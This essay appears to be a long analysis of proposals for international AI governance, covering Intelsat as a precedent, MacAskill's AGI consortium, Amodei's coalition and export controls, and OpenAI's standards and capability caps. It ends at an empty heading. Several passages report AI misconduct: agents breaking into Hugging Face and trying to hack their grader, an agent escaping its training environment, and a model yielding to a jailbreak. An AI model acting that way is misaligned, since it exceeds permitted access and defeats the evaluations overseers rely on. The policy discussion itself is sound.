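The Soviet Union could have joined Intelsat in 1964, because the treaty was open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union. But most Soviet long-distance calls were domestic, so a quota based on international traffic would have given the country little influence in a system that an American company ran. It proposed a rival, Intersputnik, in 1968 and founded it with its allies in 1971, but the organization remained small. Each member had one vote, which let Moscow contrast Intersputnik with American control of Intelsat. Historians know less about Soviet motives than about American ones, but the principle of equal votes may have been partly propaganda, since Intersputnik's members depended on Soviet technology.

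Intelsat faced stronger competition from its own members. Under the permanent agreements, a country planning a separate international system had to consult the assembly, which judged whether the system might cause Intelsat "significant economic harm" but could only make recommendations. Domestic satellites began to compete in the 1970s, and regional systems such as Europe's Eutelsat in the 1980s. President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat in 1984, and the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988.

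Intelsat had to charge every country the same rate for the same type of use. When competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it also had to cut them in poor countries, which had few alternatives and could otherwise have been charged much more. Rich members increasingly saw little reason to support Intelsat. After the Cold War ended, the United States also had less need to use satellite service to win friends abroad. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

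A small treaty organisation, ITSO, remained to protect the members' former common property, including rights to use certain positions in orbit. ITSO (2026) reports that members have lost several of these positions in recent years. In the latest case, the government that had registered the position asked to cancel it four days before a treaty amendment to protect such positions took effect. American dominance of Intelsat had ended long before, but the benefits to other members did not last as well as the satellites' early success had suggested.

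### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill and Hadshar define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that would match the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work. They compare an AGI project to Intelsat rather than to CERN or the wartime Manhattan Project because they expect AGI to be mainly commercial. They recommend starting with a few allies, giving the United States most of the votes, requiring wider support for major decisions, and renegotiating later. Intelsat took two years to go from an American law to an international agreement, and they think an AGI project might have to move as fast. They argue that the model is feasible, but they don't claim that governments should build AGI together.

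MacAskill proposes a concrete version in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), while warning that its details are almost certainly wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the chip supply. Taiwan would be left out to make it easier for China to join, though China would not be a founder either, because MacAskill assumes the United States would refuse. He admits this selection is unjust to most of the world's people but thinks a broader one may be unattainable.

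The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15%. Countries "in good standing", meaning those that agreed to stop training frontier models, would receive 10%, half split equally and half by population. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries could vote. Most matters would need a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Decisions about the models' basic aims, their deployment or the release of their weights would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

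With 52% of the votes, the United States would need nearly 15 points more to reach the two-thirds required for a major decision, almost exactly what the other founders would hold together. But if shares held by companies didn't count, and companies bought the entire 23%, the United States would hold 52/77 of the remaining votes, or about 68%, enough for two-thirds without anyone else. The only check on the United States would then be the need for at least six founders to consent.

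Members would finance the project, earn a return and ban frontier training for AI research elsewhere. The project would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Countries in good standing would get cheap but restricted access to the models, trade in AI products and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade, so they would be worse off than if the project did not exist, as in Gruber's example of the chip club.

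MacAskill acknowledges that the plan would appeal to Washington because the United States could "entrench its dominance in AI by creating a monopoly" that it largely controlled. The United States would also share the costs, attract foreign researchers and secure first claim on advanced chips. Allies could put pressure on it by threatening to withhold chipmaking machines, close their markets or build a rival project. He thinks these threats would be more plausible if governments believed AGI was close, and might not need to be very credible because the United States would concede so little. Other countries would join because they might otherwise have no influence over an American AGI.

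### Where the analogy is weakest

Intelsat tolerated competing satellites because a second network might cost it money but was unlikely to cause a disaster. An AGI project would have to stop its members and many outsiders from building competing models, which is much closer to the nuclear plans of 1946. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* commented on the Effective Altruism Forum that it would be hard, if not impossible, to keep the technology from spreading in a multinational project. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest giving full access only to a few founders, which would reduce leaks but leave most members dependent on the founders for the technology.

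Military and civilian uses were also easier to separate for satellites than they would be for AGI. Armed forces built their own classified satellites, and the United States could share civilian inventions while keeping its rocket technology to itself. An AGI that can do all economically useful mental work could presumably also plan attacks and design weapons. The authors accept that this makes an agreement harder, but reply that a project limited to close allies would have fewer trust problems, and that AI might one day help monitor whether anyone was using the models for military purposes.

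The plan's greatest difficulty is its promise to revise the initial arrangements. MacAskill's draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements no later than five years after AGI is developed or 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's members expected the American lead to shrink by the time they renegotiated, but AGI might widen the lead through recursive self-improvement. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* itself warns that the first project to reach superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could gain enough power to dominate the world. If the United States seized control of the project at that stage, its partners might be unable to make it negotiate.

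MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States may be less willing to trade later influence for early control if its dominance is growing. They leave open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member with a decisive advantage. Their main reason for optimism is that the United States depends more on allies for AI than it did for satellites. It needs Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines for its chips, so those countries could demand better terms. They also note that this dependence, though real at the start, could end once the United States had its own chip industry or owned enough chips to develop AGI. The allies might therefore lose their bargaining power before the revision they were waiting for.

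They also argue that AGI could bring such large benefits that even a small fraction would satisfy the allies. That helps explain why countries might join on unequal terms, but it gives the leader little reason to keep its promise once it no longer needs them.

MacAskill's 2026 version has more practical protections. The project would spread its data centres among the founding countries, with half the capacity in the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut the centres down. If the technology allowed, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them without two-thirds of the founders. These measures rely less on American goodwill than a promise to hold a conference does. But American forces could surround the data centres on American soil and disconnect the switches. The weights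 would also have to be usable while the model was running, so a host might be able to copy them unless the chips hid them even from whoever controlled the building.

The plan omits a simpler protection from Intelsat's history. Its 52% American share resembles the fixed quota of 1964, but it has neither the 40% cap of 1973 nor the formula that shifted ownership as use spread. Including both from the start would reduce American privilege automatically, without waiting for a conference after AGI. It would also remove much of what MacAskill thinks would persuade Washington to join.

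## A coalition of democracies under American leadership

MacAskill's plan would have nine countries own one AGI project together. Under a looser plan, AI companies would stay private and democracies would pool their control over chips. They would share chips among themselves, keep them from China, and set the rules for AI while they are ahead. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued for such a coalition since 2024. In 2026 he added that American companies must slow down, so the size of their lead matters for safety as well as power.

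### Three plans from 2024

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), an essay mainly about the good that AI could do, proposes an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As the coalition grew larger and stronger, countries that had refused would eventually be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same offer. Amodei hoped that even a temporary advantage could become a durable one. He called the optimistic outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

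*Situational Awareness* (June 2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, proposes a clearer hierarchy. He expected the US government to take over AGI development by 2027 or 2028, with close allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea joining the effort. Other countries, including dictatorships, would get peaceful uses of superintelligence and a promise that the United States would not attack them with it. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on military uses. China would get an offer only once it was clear that it had lost and had no better choice. Aschenbrenner modeled the arrangement with close allies on the 1943 agreement under which Britain and the United States pooled their atomic work. That precedent might worry allies, because Congress ended that sharing three years later.

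*Chips for Peace* (July 2024), a proposal by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, is named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. The United States and its allies would lead because they control the supply of advanced chips. Coalition members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stop outsiders from undercutting these rules. A country that refused could lose access to chips and cloud computing.

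O'Keefe's plan puts the founders under the same duty to regulate as everyone else. Amodei and Aschenbrenner rely more on the good character of democracies. All three leave open how the countries that join could overrule the United States.

### From two scenarios to a coalition

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to matching American models at lower cost. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that this made chip controls even more important. He expected that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful AI, at least for a while. He again thought this lead might last.

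Anthropic's May 2026 paper *2028* describes two possible futures. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. American AI runs much of the world economy, while Chinese companies sell only to a narrow group of autocracies. In the second, Chinese laboratories are only a few months behind, and China gains ground by adopting AI faster and selling cheap systems to poorer countries. The current gap between models is close to the one in the second future.

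To reach the first future, Anthropic recommends closing gaps in export controls, deterring distillation and promoting American AI abroad. The last is also a sales strategy for American companies, although Anthropic defends it as a way to deny China influence over countries that would otherwise use Chinese systems.

In June, Amodei returned to the coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which set out what members would give and get. They would trade chips and chipmaking equipment freely, share AI's economic benefits, for example by aligning their rules for approving new drugs, and defend one another with AI-driven cyberdefences, drones and intelligence. In exchange, they would deny chips to adversaries, reject AI-powered repression and coordinate their rules for testing dangerous models. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and gradually admit other countries that met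 its standards, ideally the whole world. Amodei wants staying outside to become steadily less attractive, and expects the coalition to "contain and outcompete" regimes that remain repressive.

Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Amodei does not say who would judge whether a country met the standards, how members would vote, or what would happen to one that left. The standards could also bind the leader. Members would need safeguards like those he recommends for the United States, including a ban on fully autonomous weapons in policing and an end to the bulk analysis of personal data that the government buys from brokers. When he wrote, US law still allowed that analysis, so the United States would have had to change its law to qualify.

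Allies soon saw that their share of AI's benefits might be insecure. *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, recounts that one day after Amodei's essay appeared, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its strongest models at the time. Amodei's coalition would share AI's benefits, but he proposed nothing that would stop Washington from issuing such an order to an ally's disadvantage.

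### Who would be bound

Amodei's essays of September and November added a call to slow down. They contain promises by Anthropic, rules for all American developers, and measures against China.

The promises are modest but partly in effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as some banks have supervisors working inside them. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and examine how it trained its models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei reported that they had begun work. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry, replied that AI companies were not giving evaluators everything employees could see, partly to protect trade secrets.

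Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The company wanted to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay. Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days after training a frontier model before using it in research on successors.

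Anthropic has also made a promise aimed at China. Speaking for the company, Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that since September 2025 it had refused to serve any firm with majority owners based in China or other restricted regions, even if the firm was located elsewhere.

The rules for all American developers are proposals to Congress. The June essay compares them to aviation safety rules. An outside tester would examine every model above a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. In September Amodei also called for companies in democracies to agree to limit the pace of progress. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express notes that they would need a waiver from competition law, because rivals who agree to slow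 down together may be breaking it.

In November he extended the proposed rules to models that companies train and use only internally. The government could stop training as well as release if capabilities passed certain limits and safeguards had not improved. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic's own trial period is less than a quarter as long, perhaps because a company that waits alone falls behind its American competitors. US agencies or private organisations licensed by the government would do the testing, so countries that joined the coalition would depend on Americans to inspect American laboratories.

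Amodei puts restrictions on China ahead of negotiations with it. He wants to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, end China's remote use of foreign data centres, and punish distillation. According to Mowshowitz, he supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for this purpose. His plan for talks has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause in development. But the November essay describes pursuing talks "while also holding the line on export controls", so China would be discussing limits on its own AI without the prospect of getting chips in return.

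### The argument in four steps

Amodei does not number his premises, but the case for widening the lead depends on four:

1. Developers need to slow down, because AI's capabilities are growing faster than the safeguards.
2. Democracies can slow down safely only while they stay ahead of China.
3. The present lead is too short for the slowdown that safety requires.
4. Export controls and measures against distillation can lengthen it.

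If all four are true, governments should widen the lead before companies slow down much. Amodei is less rigid, since he says the three steps of his September plan don't have to happen in a strict order and Anthropic has already taken one.

The evidence for the first premise is recent. In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about future dangers. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task in the summer of 2026. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei fears that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. This is his personal estimate, but the attack is documented,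 and several companies have had milder incidents.

Critics reject this premise for opposite reasons. President Trump dismissed fear of AI as a "hoax". Mowshowitz thinks that even Anthropic's best practices are badly inadequate, and that Amodei gives no reason for his claim that careful companies can build AI safely. If Mowshowitz is right, an extra year or two might not be enough, and the calculation about leads would have to assume a longer delay.

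### Why China's position matters

The second premise concerns what the Chinese government might do with the strongest AI. Dictators have always needed enforcers to watch and punish people, and enforcers can refuse. Anthropic argues in the May paper that AI could remove this limit. It points to Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. Claude Mythos Preview can find software flaws and combine them into attacks by itself. Anthropic adds that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese state could have used it against American infrastructure.

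In June, Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, and why factories, energy and alliances would suddenly matter so little. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those things irrelevant.

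The argument about repression is stronger than the one about swordsmen because it relies on what the Chinese state already does. It gives other countries a good reason to prefer that China not lead, but it does not show that they would be safe under an unlimited American lead. Amodei himself warns that governments and companies in democracies could use AI to seize power, which is why he calls for checks on both in his June essay.

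How much a slowdown would endanger the lead depends on how far China slows down too. Let L be the American lead in months, D the number of months by which American companies delay their progress, and k the share of that delay that also holds China back. The lead afterwards is

L − (1 − k)D.

If China made all its progress independently, a 12-month American delay would not slow it (k = 0), and today's US lead of roughly seven months would become a Chinese lead of five. If half the delay spread to China (k = 0.5), the United States would still be one month ahead.

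Some of the delay would certainly spread to Chinese laboratories, because they learn so much from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. It estimates that limits on American compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, since each further step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. For example, a 16-to-1 compute advantage is four doublings, and American laboratories would lose only one of them if they gave up half their compute.

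By the same formula, blocking distillation could leave the United States worse off in a long slowdown. Suppose that blocking all copying raised the American lead from 7 months to the 13 that its advantage in compute might produce by itself, but reduced k from 0.5 to 0. After a 12-month delay, the United States would be one month ahead whether or not it had blocked copying. Blocking would help if the delay were shorter and hurt if it were longer. The value of 0.5 is invented, and no defence could stop all copying, but a government planning a long slowdown should not assume that every measure that widens its lead will help.

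### How large a lead would be enough

Amodei hopes that a slowdown could buy "an extra year or two". If China did not slow down at all, a delay that long would require a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is the lead Anthropic wants. Anthropic does not derive its figure this way, so the match may be a coincidence, but it makes the third premise concrete. The present lead would be too short for a one-year delay unless China were also delayed by at least about 40% as long.

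A target like this would partly answer Qian's question about how large a lead is enough, but Anthropic doesn't treat it as a limit. In its preferred future the lead is 12 to 24 months and still growing, and the May paper describes the competition with China as having no finish line. In September Amodei asked for a lead "as large as possible", wording that NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* traces to the Biden administration. If a larger lead is always better, there is no point at which American companies have enough of a lead to slow down.

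People who oppose slowing down can use the same reasoning. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, as saying that "every month counts" because the United States is only six to nine months ahead. The atomic talks of 1946 suggest that a bigger lead might not persuade them to slow down, since the United States refused to stop making bombs during the negotiations even though it had a monopoly on them.

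Anthropic's conduct is better than this reading of its papers implies. It delayed its own training when the lead was far below 12 months. By Mowshowitz's account, Amodei also argued in November that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions now. That position is sensible, but it weakens the third premise. If the present lead is enough for the precautions Amodei wants from Congress, Congress does not need to wait for new export controls before requiring them.

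### Two uses of export controls

Export controls can give leading AI companies more time for safety work. A laboratory with fewer chips can train fewer large models and test fewer ideas, so it falls further behind. The leading companies can then test their models for longer without fearing that a Chinese one will overtake them. Anthropic also argues that companies in a close race cut corners, and that governments hesitate to regulate them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticizes the race, traces the American controls partly to compute governance, the idea that governments can control AI by controlling chips.

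The same shortage helps American companies commercially. Chinese companies need chips to serve customers as well as to train models, so a shortage leaves more of the world market to their American competitors, who can spend the extra revenue on more chips. In its first scenario, Anthropic describes the result as a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which the lead attracts allies and the allies strengthen the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but thinks this is no reason to let Amodei decide how the industry should restrain itself.

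One way to separate the two purposes is to ask what Chinese laboratories could do to get the controls lifted. Anthropic has real complaints about their safety practices. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025. In CAISI tests that used a common trick to get around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But under the June plan, a Chinese laboratory that fixed all this would still get no chips until its government also met the coalition's political conditions.

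Defenders of the controls can reply that a laboratory cannot promise what its government will do. Beijing could use a well-tested model for surveillance or war, and no foreign inspector could prevent that. This is a good reason to restrict chips that might end up with the Chinese army or police, but a weaker one for refusing to say what evidence or inspections would lead to an exemption.

The fourth premise, that controls can widen the lead, has some support. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge". But the controls have not kept Chinese models far behind. Anthropic blames smuggling, distillation and the rental of American chips in Southeast Asia. Renting is hard to stop without help from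 countries in the region, many of which Trump antagonised in the 2025 trade war, as NDTV notes.

Washington is also divided. The Trump administration has been willing to sell China Nvidia's fairly advanced H200 chips, while Beijing has avoided them to build up its own industry. That choice is consistent with the fear that American restrictions will eventually push China to build a chip industry that Washington cannot restrict. Anthropic sees little sign of this so far, because China still cannot make the most advanced chips or enough of the fast memory they need.

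### Would China accept second place?

A lead is safer if the country behind accepts it. The law professor Peter Salib argues that China will not accept being permanently second, and he proposes a bargain between the two countries in place of the attempt to keep it there. His objection applies even if American motives are good, because Chinese leaders would still depend on the restraint of a country whose decisions they could not control, which Pettit would call domination.

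Any such trade would have to give both countries more than they expect from racing. Suppose racing is worth 4 to each side after allowing for the risk of disaster. An agreement in which the United States keeps its lead and China gets nothing might be worth 8 to the United States and 2 to China, so China would refuse it. If the United States gave China chips or market access worth 3 in return for inspections, each side would get 5, which is more than either expects from racing. But the United States would have to accept a smaller lead, and it could not recover the chips if China later expelled the inspectors. Delivering the chips in small batches after each round of inspections would limit the loss.

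Anthropic expects talks on safety to go best when the United States has a large advantage. History only partly supports this. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons in 1946, but it reached no agreement to control them. The first agreement limiting long-range missiles, SALT I, came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up. But European governments did accept American terms for Intelsat, the satellite communications consortium, because they were far behind. They also expected to catch up and had a promise that the terms would change, and Anthropic's proposal offers China neither that prospect nor such a promise.

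A country that expects to fall permanently behind may act before it is too late. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma. China can already retaliate, because it supplies many components for American data centres and most of the rare earths used in precision weapons. NDTV reports that Washington has been careful not to provoke new limits on these exports. Chip controls might therefore slow both countries, but a slowdown caused by a trade war would not necessarily give the companies more time for safety research.

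The New Indian Express applies a model of a two-player race to Amodei's September essay. Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, built the model around the gap between the players, the winner's prize, the cost of losing control of AI, and doubt about whether the prize exists. Depending on these four values, both players pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear being cheated, or the leader pauses while the other sprints to overtake it. Amodei worries about the last case. In the model, cutting the trailing player's chip supply does not end the sprint, but making that player more afraid of a catastrophe does.

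This result would favour showing Chinese scientists the evidence on dangerous AI behaviour. According to the newspaper, Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident reports with Beijing. But the model describes what the trailing player wants to do. If controls kept enough chips out of China, China could not sprint even if it wanted to. The finding therefore matters most if chips keep getting past the controls, as they have so far.

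Compliance with an agreement would also be hard to verify. Amodei cites SALT as the model for his third level of cooperation with China, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Satellites could count missile silos, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Inspectors would have to go inside, which would require far more trust than SALT did, and the chip controls make that trust harder to build.

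### Responses from China

Chinese state media rejected the September essay within days. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) reproduces the criticism from the Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper. In a passage quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newspaper said that Amodei wanted to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" and to shut China out of global AI governance.

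The second charge is only partly fair. Amodei's September plan includes coordination with China, and the June coalition could in theory admit any country. But China would join after the democracies had agreed on the rules, and the June conditions would require it to give up forms of surveillance its government relies on. The first charge is closer to what Amodei and Anthropic have written. Both want a large American lead, though they see it as protection against a worse hegemony.

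The Global Times is a poor guide to what Chinese officials might accept in private, and Chinese opinion is not uniform. Anthropic acknowledges that a growing number of researchers in China's laboratories and policy institutes worry about the dangers of AI, and that executives there complain openly about the shortage of chips while officials and state media tend to call the controls useless. The Fudan analysts took the June essay seriously enough to publish an English-language study of it within four days, which also discussed the Commerce Department's order. For a Chinese reader, the order was a reminder that Washington could cut off any foreign user, including those in the democracies Amodei hoped to recruit.

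Some objections from outside China have less to do with rivalry. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* agrees with Amodei about the scale of the danger and concludes from it that a coalition of democracies is too small. It argues that the countries most exposed to biological attacks and cyberattacks should help write the standards for testing and reporting, whether or not they belong to the coalition. Many of them build no frontier models and could offer the coalition little in return for a say, yet a dangerous model released in California or Hangzhou could harm them as badly as it harmed its makers.

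## Oversight designed by the leading developers

Amodei's coalition leaves most of the rule-making to governments. OpenAI and Google have done more to design oversight bodies, and since September 2026 they have been setting one up with Anthropic. Any inspector of frontier AI would spend much of its time in these three companies' laboratories, so the companies are helping to design their own inspection, but they also know better than almost anyone what an inspector should look for.

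### OpenAI's proposals from 2023 to mid-2026

In May 2023, six months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, by its chief executive Altman, president Brockman and chief scientist Sutskever. They expected the world to need something like the IAEA for the most advanced AI, an international authority that would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed and secured their models. It would cover every project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. *Governance of superintelligence* also suggested that leading developers could coordinate if governments combined many existing projects into one, or if everyone agreed to cap how fast capabilities grew each year.

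OpenAI's leaders wanted the international authority to leave weaker models alone. The Decoder quotes their warning against applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar". They also rejected the idea of stopping superintelligence, because that would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and might still fail. But the authority would also need a good deal of surveillance to find every large project.

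Altman changed his emphasis in a July 2024 Washington Post article, *Who will control the future of AI?*, which presented a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI led by authoritarian governments. He called for an American-led coalition of like-minded countries, with better security at laboratories, more data centres, and rules on what to export and to whom. He now treated the IAEA as only one possible model. Another was a network of national safety institutes, with a fund to help countries buy computing capacity if they accepted democratic rules for AI.

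The idea of an inspecting agency came up again in May 2026, hours before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member. He thought it could resemble the IAEA and begin by linking CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, with safety institutes abroad.

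OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published three weeks later, would make CAISI the main federal institution for frontier safety. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). The blueprint puts the American government at the centre on the practical grounds that it has classified intelligence, secure computers, and expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons that no company can replicate.

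In July Altman proposed a "US-led international forum" in the Financial Times. It would set standards, analyse risks, and make the technology "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). A country that stayed out could therefore lose access to American models. Altman also argued that no single country should dominate AI, but the United States would lead his forum and American companies would supply the technology.

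### The standards proposal of September 2026

OpenAI published its most detailed international plan, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, on 21 September 2026, two days before Altman spoke at the UN Security Council. Its main concern is recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI warned could leave people unable to oversee research they no longer understood. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a preview of such dangers, although it said self-improvement had not directly caused the break-in.

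Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* that CAISI and national industry bodies would coordinate standard-setting and work with the safety institutes of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. China is not on the list. OpenAI wants the process to consult makers of open and closed models, independent experts and universities, and to avoid favouring any company, country or business model. It cites aviation and financial stability as fields where countries share technical standards while keeping their own authority.

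The standards could cover three areas:

- *Progress towards self-improvement*, including how much of the research inside a company AI does without people.
- *Human oversight*, including which kinds of automated research should trigger an immediate review by a person.
- *Incidents*, with common severity levels and common rules for classifying, tracking and reporting them.

The third area would be useful even if nobody could enforce it. *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026) reports that, on the weekend before OpenAI published its plan, American and Chinese officials had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. A promise to do so means little until both sides agree on which incidents are serious enough to report. OpenAI wants the severity scale to cover accidents during testing and after release, so it would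 have included the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* adds that OpenAI wants secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to warn each other about new vulnerabilities.

OpenAI said the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements for AI models". Each government would decide whether to write them into its own law.

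The 2026 plan omits much of what OpenAI's founders proposed in 2023. Their international authority would have had the power to enter laboratories, demand audits and restrict the deployment of models, but the 2026 standards give no international body any of these powers. The founders suggested compute as one possible trigger for inspection, while the 2026 plan identifies frontier models by their scores on capability benchmarks. An American government centre now has the coordinating role that the founders had proposed for the international authority.

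OpenAI still supported binding rules. Two weeks earlier, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) had asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements based on capability, and for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. The binding rules in OpenAI's programme are therefore now national. Such a law could protect people in Nairobi and Seoul from an unsafe American model, but they would have no say in it and could not stop a later Congress from repealing it.

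OpenAI also appealed to American interests. Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards* quotes the company's claim that leading now will determine whether AI "strengthens the networks that the United States and its allies already have". This argument may be necessary to persuade Washington, but it gives other governments reason to wonder whether CAISI would choose a standard that was better for safety over one that was better for American companies.

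### Altman's three endgames

In October Altman described to his employees three ways the race to build the most advanced AI might end. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported his remarks and called the three outcomes proposals the industry had discussed. Infobae, an Argentine news site, summarises the report.

In the first plan, which Altman reportedly favoured, an international agency modelled on the IAEA audits the most powerful systems before release and controls how much compute the world uses. In the second, which he called the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, the leading laboratories merge into one organisation. In the third, which he called the "Eliezer plan" after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, one developer is first to build a system that can improve itself. Its economic lead then grows until it can cut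 every rival off from AI chips, which Altman compared to melting everyone else's chips. He called this outcome terrible and said he included it only for completeness.

Altman reportedly prefers an agency that would review models before release, which OpenAI's September standards expressly would not do. The two positions are compatible if the standards are a first step, since inspectors need agreed measurements before they can enforce anything. But OpenAI has not published a timetable for moving from the standards to such an agency, and it plans to take up to a year to decide which final arrangement to support. Altman's remarks, made to employees and reported second-hand, are also a weaker commitment than a published proposal.

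OpenAI is still competing. Infobae reports that in September the company backed a plan to secure 10 gigawatts of computing capacity for about $500 billion. A laboratory that expects an agency to control compute one day has a reason to acquire as much as it can first, because negotiators often base quotas on what each party already has. Intelsat's founders, for example, allocated votes according to forecasts of telephone traffic.

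### A shared limit on capability

On 30 November Altman and Brockman returned to the 2023 idea of limiting capability. In a post, they proposed that laboratories agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limit could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. They wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

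Altman and Brockman argued that careful laboratories need shared rules so they do not fall behind. They said OpenAI's pause in September, after an agent escaped from its training environment, came "at a real competitive cost". Amodei makes a similar argument about democracies and China.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a text has N words (or pieces of words), and the model gave the word that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

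perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower scores are better. Perplexity keeps falling as models improve, so it remains useful when most models get nearly everything right on an exam. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure a week earlier and published the company's scores.

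Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would be a difficult basis for a treaty. Developers would have to agree on a secret set of test texts, because a model is better at predicting text it has already read. They would also have to allow for the tools a company adds after training, which can make a model far more dangerous without changing its perplexity. Perplexity is also a poor guide to how a model compares with people. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that even quite small models of that time predicted text better than humans did, although AI could not yet do most human jobs.

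The post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it, or what would happen to any that did not, so governments do not yet have an agreement to sign.

### One builder for everyone

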